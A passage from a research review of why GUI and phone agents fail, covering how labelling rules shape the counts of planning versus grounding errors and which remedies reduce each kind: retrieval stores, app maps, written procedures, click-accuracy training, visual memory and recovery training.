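| He and colleagues | Failures on 42 combined phone tasks | Trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B | – | One label | No grounding category |

How often a category appears depends heavily on how many labels each run can have. Dong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both adapted their categories from MAST and included one for violating the specification. It accounts for 14.8% of failures in the audit, where each run has one label, and for 73% or 87% where a run can have several. The agents and tasks also differ, but an agent that goes in circles has usually also failed to do what the user asked, and a labeller limited to one label has to choose between the two.

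A made-up example shows how much the rule alone can change the numbers. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 3% chance of a planning error and a 1% chance of a grounding error, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a run of $n$ steps contains at least one error of a kind with rate $q$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Over 50 steps, 78% of runs contain a planning error, 39% contain a grounding error, and 87% contain at least one of the two. Among the runs with an error, a labeller who records every error finds planning errors in 90% and grounding errors in 46%. For the same agent, a labeller who records only the first error assigns about 75% of those runs to planning and 25% to grounding. Recording every error also produces higher shares on longer tasks, even if the agent is no worse at any single step.

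In this example, planning errors rank first under either rule, so the rule explains differences in size better than differences in ranking. The type of interface seems to affect the ranking more. The best evidence is Choi and colleagues' comparison of OSWorld and WebForge, which used the same model, categories and kind of judge. Grounding errors occurred in 27.5% of OSWorld tasks and 70.0% of WebForge tasks, a difference too large to be due to chance in a sample of 50 WebForge tasks.

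Fixing one kind of failure can also make another more visible. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Codex four extra tools for working with files and databases. The share of its failed runs that ended too soon fell from 26% to 12%, while the share in which it acted against its own reasoning rose by 12 points and the share with weak checking by nine. They suggest that the agent kept going long enough to make later mistakes. The agent also failed less often overall, so a larger share of failures doesn't necessarily mean more of them.

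The agents' age probably matters for similar reasons. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed 85% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues labelled, and GPT-5.4 mini failed about four fifths of OSWorld, so both are much weaker than the best current agents. If newer models locate their targets on the screen more accurately, the grounding shares in the table are too high for them.

The choice of labeller can reverse the ranking of error types. Tran and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning, but a Qwen model labelling the same runs did not. Choi and colleagues report no agreement figure for their judge. Their rule requires the agent's reasoning to name the right target, so it may exclude real grounding errors when the agent wrote too little about what it meant to press.

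Wu et al. and Dong et al. used the most similar rules, giving each failed run one label for an early error. Both found more planning errors than grounding errors when planning is defined in the wide sense (38 to 13 in Wu et al. and 43 to 9 in Dong et al.). Only Dong et al. counted invented features separately.

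## What helps with each failure

Trying a remedy can help show whether two kinds of failure share a cause. If giving an agent a written procedure improves its plans but leaves its taps as inaccurate as before, the two failures probably have different causes. The evidence is patchy because developers tend to change several things at once and report only the overall success rate. The most useful studies change one part of the agent at a time, or count each kind of failure before and after the change.

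### Separate examples for planning and tapping

The phone agent Mobile-Agent-RAG has two stores of examples, one for its planner and one for its executor. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the agent and introduced the term "strategic hallucination", argue that a planner needs general experience of how people complete a task, while an executor needs precise knowledge of a particular app. They built the agent on Mobile-Agent-E, which has the same main parts but not the two stores.

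The plan store contains tasks that people carried out on real phones, each with the shortest sequence of steps that reliably worked. The action store has a separate section for each app, and each entry contains a subtask, a screenshot and the action that worked there. The agent uses them as follows:

1. Software compares the meaning of the user's instruction with the instructions in the plan store and retrieves the three most similar tasks with their steps.
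2. The planner reads these examples and the first screenshot, then writes an overall plan and a first subtask.
3. Before each action, the software searches the current app's section of the action store for the subtask most like the current one.
4. The executor reads the retrieved example alongside the current screen and chooses an action.
5. Other parts of the agent check what the action did and write down facts that it will need later.
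6. The planner updates the plan and the next subtask, and the agent returns to stage 3.

The agent uses the retrieved plans only for the first version of its plan. It bases later revisions on its notes, its progress and, after repeated errors, a log of what went wrong.

One stored task is to find a hotpot restaurant near a university campus and write its address and rating in the notes app. The steps are to search in the maps app, tap the first result, scroll for details, return to the home screen, open the notes app, tap "+" and then "text", and type the answer. An agent that has read these steps has little reason to look for a "Send to Notes" button in the maps app.

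With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, Mobile-Agent-RAG succeeded at 76% of tasks and Mobile-Agent-E at 48%. These rates imply 25 test tasks and a gap of seven, six of them in the harder categories of restaurants, shopping and travel. Newer models may gain less from retrieval. It raised the share of each task completed by 17.4 percentage points with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but by only 7.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better than Gemini without retrieval.

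Some runs here counted as successes even though the agent left items on the task's checklist unfinished. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 84% of runs counted as successes, but the agent completed an average of only 79.6% of each task's checklist. If every successful run had completed its whole checklist, that average would be at least 84%.

Zhou and colleagues also removed each store in turn. Without the action store, the agent made more wrong and repeated actions and succeeded less often. Without the plan store, the largest share of a task it could complete fell. This is roughly consistent with the two failures having different causes. But nobody counted invented features, so the result doesn't show that retrieval prevents strategic hallucinations in the narrow sense. It also doesn't show that the executor learned to work out where to tap, because a stored tap includes its coordinates, which the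 executor could copy if the screen looked the same.

It is also unclear how much the stores would help with unfamiliar tasks. The plan store comes from half of the same 50-task benchmark as the test tasks, and tasks within a category use much the same apps and steps. For example, one stored restaurant task is about ramen, and one test task appears to be about burgers. Zhou and colleagues say that both stores come from the 25 training tasks, but they give the size of the plan store as 25 documents in one place and 50 in another. They also describe the action examples as "for our evaluation set". If either store included test tasks, the agent had some of the answers in advance.

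### Maps of an app and written procedures

A plan from a similar task can still include a screen that the current app lacks. *Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) addresses this by giving the agent a map of the app. Each node is a screen, and each edge is an action that leads from one screen to another. Software builds the first version of the map from the app's code and corrects it as the agent explores.

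A language model picks the screen that best matches the user's goal. A conventional search algorithm then finds the cheapest route there:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is a sequence of $N$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from the current screen to the target, and $\kappa(a_i)$ is the weight of action $a_i$. Ma and colleagues give every action the same weight, so the algorithm returns the route with the fewest actions. For example, the route for adding a new event type in a calendar app goes from the opening screen to the main screen, then to the settings, and then to the event types page. The software turns this route into written instructions for the agent.

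The route can't contain a screen that is missing from the map. Ma and colleagues say that this eliminates hallucinations in high-level planning, but the guarantee depends on the map's accuracy. Their code analysis can include transitions that never happen in practice. The language model can also choose the wrong destination, and the map doesn't cover what the agent should do once it arrives.

On 43 AndroidWorld tasks in five apps that agents had found difficult, the method raised the success rates of three agents: DroidRun by 12 percentage points, MobileUse by 2 and T3A by up to 14. If these figures are averages over tasks, DroidRun completed about five more tasks, MobileUse about one more and T3A up to about six more.

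In a second test, DroidRun had to find the privacy policy in each AndroidWorld app within ten steps. It averaged 3.8 steps with the map and 6.1 without it, but its success rate was 60% either way. The map evidently reduced unnecessary steps, but it is unknown whether it also reduced hallucinations, because Ma and colleagues did not sort the failures by type.

Researchers can test the effect of written procedures more precisely by keeping the tasks the same and varying only the text. Hsiung, Chen and colleagues did this in *PGGA* with 57 tasks in an iPhone's settings, such as changing the device's language. Each model attempted the tasks with the task description alone, with a procedure that GPT-5.4 had written after a web search, and with an "expert" plan that a model had written from the correct recorded actions.

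The table gives element accuracy (the share of steps in which the model located the correct element), then the share of whole tasks completed. PGGA-2B is ShowUI-2B after further training on web tasks that came with plans.

| Model | Task alone | Procedure from the web | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 46.5% / 1.8% | 46.5% / 3.5% | 50.2% / 3.5% |
| GTA1-7B | 40.7% / 0.0% | 65.2% / 29.8% | 83.0% / 45.6% |
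| PGGA-2B | 57.3% / 7.0% | 76.8% / 19.3% | 91.3% / 54.4% |

GTA1-7B missed 59% of elements when given only the task and 17% when given the expert plan. The plan therefore removed about 70% of its misses. Text cannot make a model better at locating an element it has already chosen, so most of the misses without the plan must have come from choosing the wrong element, even though the measure looks like a test of grounding.

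With the expert plan, GTA1-7B chose the right type of action 99.6% of the time, but its element accuracy was lower. Hsiung and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing what to do and finding it on the screen. However, the model also chose the right type of action in 98.8% of steps without any plan, when it completed no tasks. Correctly choosing to tap is therefore very little evidence that the model knows what to tap.

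ShowUI-2B hardly benefited from the expert plan, but after training, the same model gained 34 points in element accuracy from it. A correct plan helps only if the executor can follow it, so someone who tested only the original model might have concluded that lack of knowledge was not the problem.

The procedures from the web also caused trouble. With them, PGGA-2B got slightly more individual steps right than GTA1-7B, but it completed 11 tasks while GTA1-7B completed 17. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that PGGA-2B follows instructions too literally, so a missing or irrelevant step can derail it, while GTA1-7B can sometimes work around the fault. Similarly, a procedure written for another version of the software could lead an agent to plan on using a menu that doesn't exist, even if the agent would not have invented one itself.

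### Training that rewards accurate clicks

GTA1-7B learned to click accurately through a training method that leaves out planning. Developers usually train a grounding model to predict the exact centre of an element, which penalises it for clicking elsewhere on a button even though any point on the button would work. Yang and colleagues instead reward the model whenever it clicks inside the element.

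During training, the model sees a screenshot and a description of the target, and gives $N$ answers. Answer $n$ earns a reward $r_n$ of 1 if it falls inside the target's box and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then compares each reward with the others:

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $N$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_n$ more likely and those with a negative $A_n$ less likely. If two of eight answers hit the target, $A_n$ is 1.73 for each hit and −0.58 for each miss. If all eight hit or all eight miss, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that example.

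GTA1-7B located 50.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 42.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model it was apparently trained from. When Yang and colleagues also rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning first, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell to 46.9%, although it rose slightly on an easier test. In a separate experiment, they trained a model that had to take the whole task and its history into account, and reasoning raised its success on AndroidWorld from 39% to 44%. Reasoning seems to help when the model still has to decide what to press, and to do little when it has already been given a description of the target.

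Every training example has a correct box, so the model never gets a reward for reporting that the target is missing. This shows on OSWorld-G, which includes instructions that the model should refuse. GTA1-7B beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B in all four of the other categories, but neither model refused any of these instructions. OpenCUA-32B, which appears to be the starting point for GTA1-32B, refused 7.4% of them, and GTA1-32B refused none. The percentages fit a set of 54 instructions, so this is a drop from four correct refusals to zero.

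Four refusals are too few to show that the training did harm. But the training clearly improved the models' aim without reducing fabricated locations, which is good evidence that the two errors have different causes. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) crops the screenshot and asks again. This method has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the target is on the screen.

### Memories that help planning and hurt aim

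Choi and colleagues measured both kinds of failure before and after they gave an agent a visual memory. They stored each step from recordings of people using computers as a subtask, an action and an image. When the agent, GPT-5.4 mini, worked on an OSWorld task, it received images from similar stored steps.

The experiment compared three versions. The first supplied full screenshots. The second cropped them to the area where the past action took effect. The third, AGMem, also used crops, but searched only recordings with similar subtasks and added examples of mistakes followed by corrections. The table shows the share of 316 tasks with each kind of failure, as labelled by a language model.

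| Memory | Success | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Hidden operation blindness | Grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Crops | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Including full screenshots from earlier steps cut cognitive failures by 7.6 points but raised grounding errors by 8.6. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that old screenshots help the agent keep track of where it is in the task, but also fill its input with buttons irrelevant to the current step. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if both failures had the same cause.

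Better target choices could also explain the rise in grounding errors. Under the strict definition, an agent that chooses the right target more often has more chances to make a grounding error, even if it locates targets as accurately as before. The results with crops suggest this is not the full explanation, because cognitive failures fell further, to 72.4%, yet grounding errors also fell, to 32.1%. Grounding errors were still more common than with no memory, so some of the rise may come from better choices and some from clutter.

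Only AGMem reduced all four types of failure. Because it added the narrower search and the examples of recovery together, the table can't show which made the difference. One case suggests that the recovery examples can help an agent recover from a grounding error by choosing a better next step. In the VLC task, the agent had missed the Play button and assumed that the video was playing. AGMem detected the error and supplied examples of similar corrections, and the agent then pressed Ctrl+N to reopen the dialog and completed the task.

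Neither full screenshots nor AGMem changed the success rate on WebForge's crowded web pages, where grounding errors were the most common failure. The agent completed one task in 50 in every condition, even though there were fewer grounding errors on desktop software.

Like AGMem, Jin and colleagues' training for HalluClear reduced both kinds of failure. That result is hard to explain if each failure has a separate cause and remedy. But the benefit may have been uneven, since the training barely improved UI-TARS-1.5-7B's grounding accuracy on AndroidControl when the model was given only the goal.

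### Notes, checks and a division of labour

Some of the largest gains come from having the agent take notes and check the result of each action, though neither adds knowledge of apps or skill at locating buttons. When Zhou and colleagues removed Mobile-Agent-RAG's note-taking component, its success rate fell from 76% to 20%. Most of its tasks end with a written summary, and without notes the agent can't summarise reviews that it no longer sees. Removing the component that checks results lowered success to 24%.

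Both losses are much larger than the 28-point gap between Mobile-Agent-RAG and Mobile-Agent-E. Without the checks, the executor's accuracy in choosing and carrying out actions stayed about the same, but small mistakes grew until the task failed.

Favreau and colleagues found something similar with the agent that solved every AndroidWorld task at least once in three attempts. They tested an earlier version, which split the work among five model-driven parts, on a subset of 90 tasks. It completed 79.4% of them, but only 53.3% when the five parts were merged into one. The 95% confidence interval for this 26.1-point loss is 16.7 to 35.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The team reasons that a single model loses track of what matters because it has to read plans, screen contents and action logs all at once.

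Removing any other single feature changed success by between −3.3 and +0.6 points, which is within the noise. These features included a detector for repeated actions, a check that the right text had appeared in a field, and a final check that the agent had met the goal. Some of the features may do overlapping work, since together they raised a single-model agent's success by 11.7 points.

Favreau and colleagues also tested which parts need a strong model. They ran every part on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, except the part that decides the next action, which kept a strong model. The success rate was 79.4%, compared with 78.9% when every part ran on a strong model. When the deciding part also ran on the small model, the success rate fell to 10.0%.

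The part that lists subgoals at the start was among those that performed just as well with a small model. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that a plan written in advance makes little difference on average. The decisions that matter are made at each step, with the screen in view. The executor also worked with a small model, but that is weak evidence that locating screen elements is easy. This agent reads the phone's own list of elements as well as the screenshot, so its executor doesn't have to work out every position from pixels.

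An agent can improve a great deal without a remedy for its most common error. Favreau and colleagues designed their features around six kinds of failure they had seen in a simple single-model agent. When they ran that agent again and labelled its 105 failures, the six kinds accounted for only 43. The largest single group was 31 perception and grounding errors, which none of the six kinds covers. These errors may have been so common partly because the simple agent worked without screenshots. How much a remedy helps is a poor guide to how common the failure it addresses was.

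### Recovering from each kind of mistake

Besides preventing errors, developers can help agents recover from them. Bu and colleagues had agents take over failed desktop runs and compared recovery by type of mistake. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases, four from each of 304 failed runs. A mistake could be labeled as more than one type.

The table shows how often agents went on to complete the task, averaged over five strong agents.

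| What went wrong | Labelled runs | Completed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |
| Pressed the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Took an action that changed nothing | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Used an unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lacked knowledge of the software or field | 31 | 22.9% |
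| Chose a wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Worked on the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failed to stop when finished or stuck | 13 | 11.1% |

Agents recovered from grounding failures more often than from any type of planning error, such as a skipped step or a misunderstood goal. Bu and colleagues conclude that planning errors are much harder to recover from than execution errors. The groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the overlapping labels make the comparison less clear, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

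The distinction between planning and grounding doesn't fully explain why agents recover from some mistakes more often than others. How visible the mistake is may matter more. Pressing the wrong button and editing the wrong file can both be target-selection errors, in which the agent aims accurately at the wrong thing. Yet agents recovered in 43.1% of cases after pressing the wrong button and in 12.7% after editing the wrong file. This is probably because the wrong button usually opens something unexpected, while an edit to the wrong column of a spreadsheet looks much like an edit to the right one.

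Recovering from an error of any kind also depends on clicking accurately. GPT-5.1 noticed that something had gone wrong in 33.9% of cases when it worked alone and in 34.6% when Jedi-7B located the elements for it. But when it took over immediately after the error, it completed 23.4% of tasks alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. On its own, it could often work out how to fix the error but could not click on the right element.

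Bu and colleagues also trained agents to recover from errors. Their software ran many attempts at each task and returned to points where an agent often went wrong. When a run failed, the software went back to the mistake and tried again with advice drawn from neighbouring attempts. This produced examples of agents correcting their own errors, whatever the type.

Agents' corrections improved training more than people's did, which suggests that people and agents make different mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 steps from human recordings completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks. Replacing a tenth of those steps with people's corrections of their own mistakes raised this to 16.1%, while using agents' corrections instead raised it to 18.8%.

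Training on a larger share of corrections sometimes lowered performance. With training data that came entirely from agents, the model completed 21.4% of tasks when 10% of the steps were corrections and 14.8% when 30% were. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to ineffective reflection, and found that even their better models sometimes wasted steps reconsidering earlier actions.
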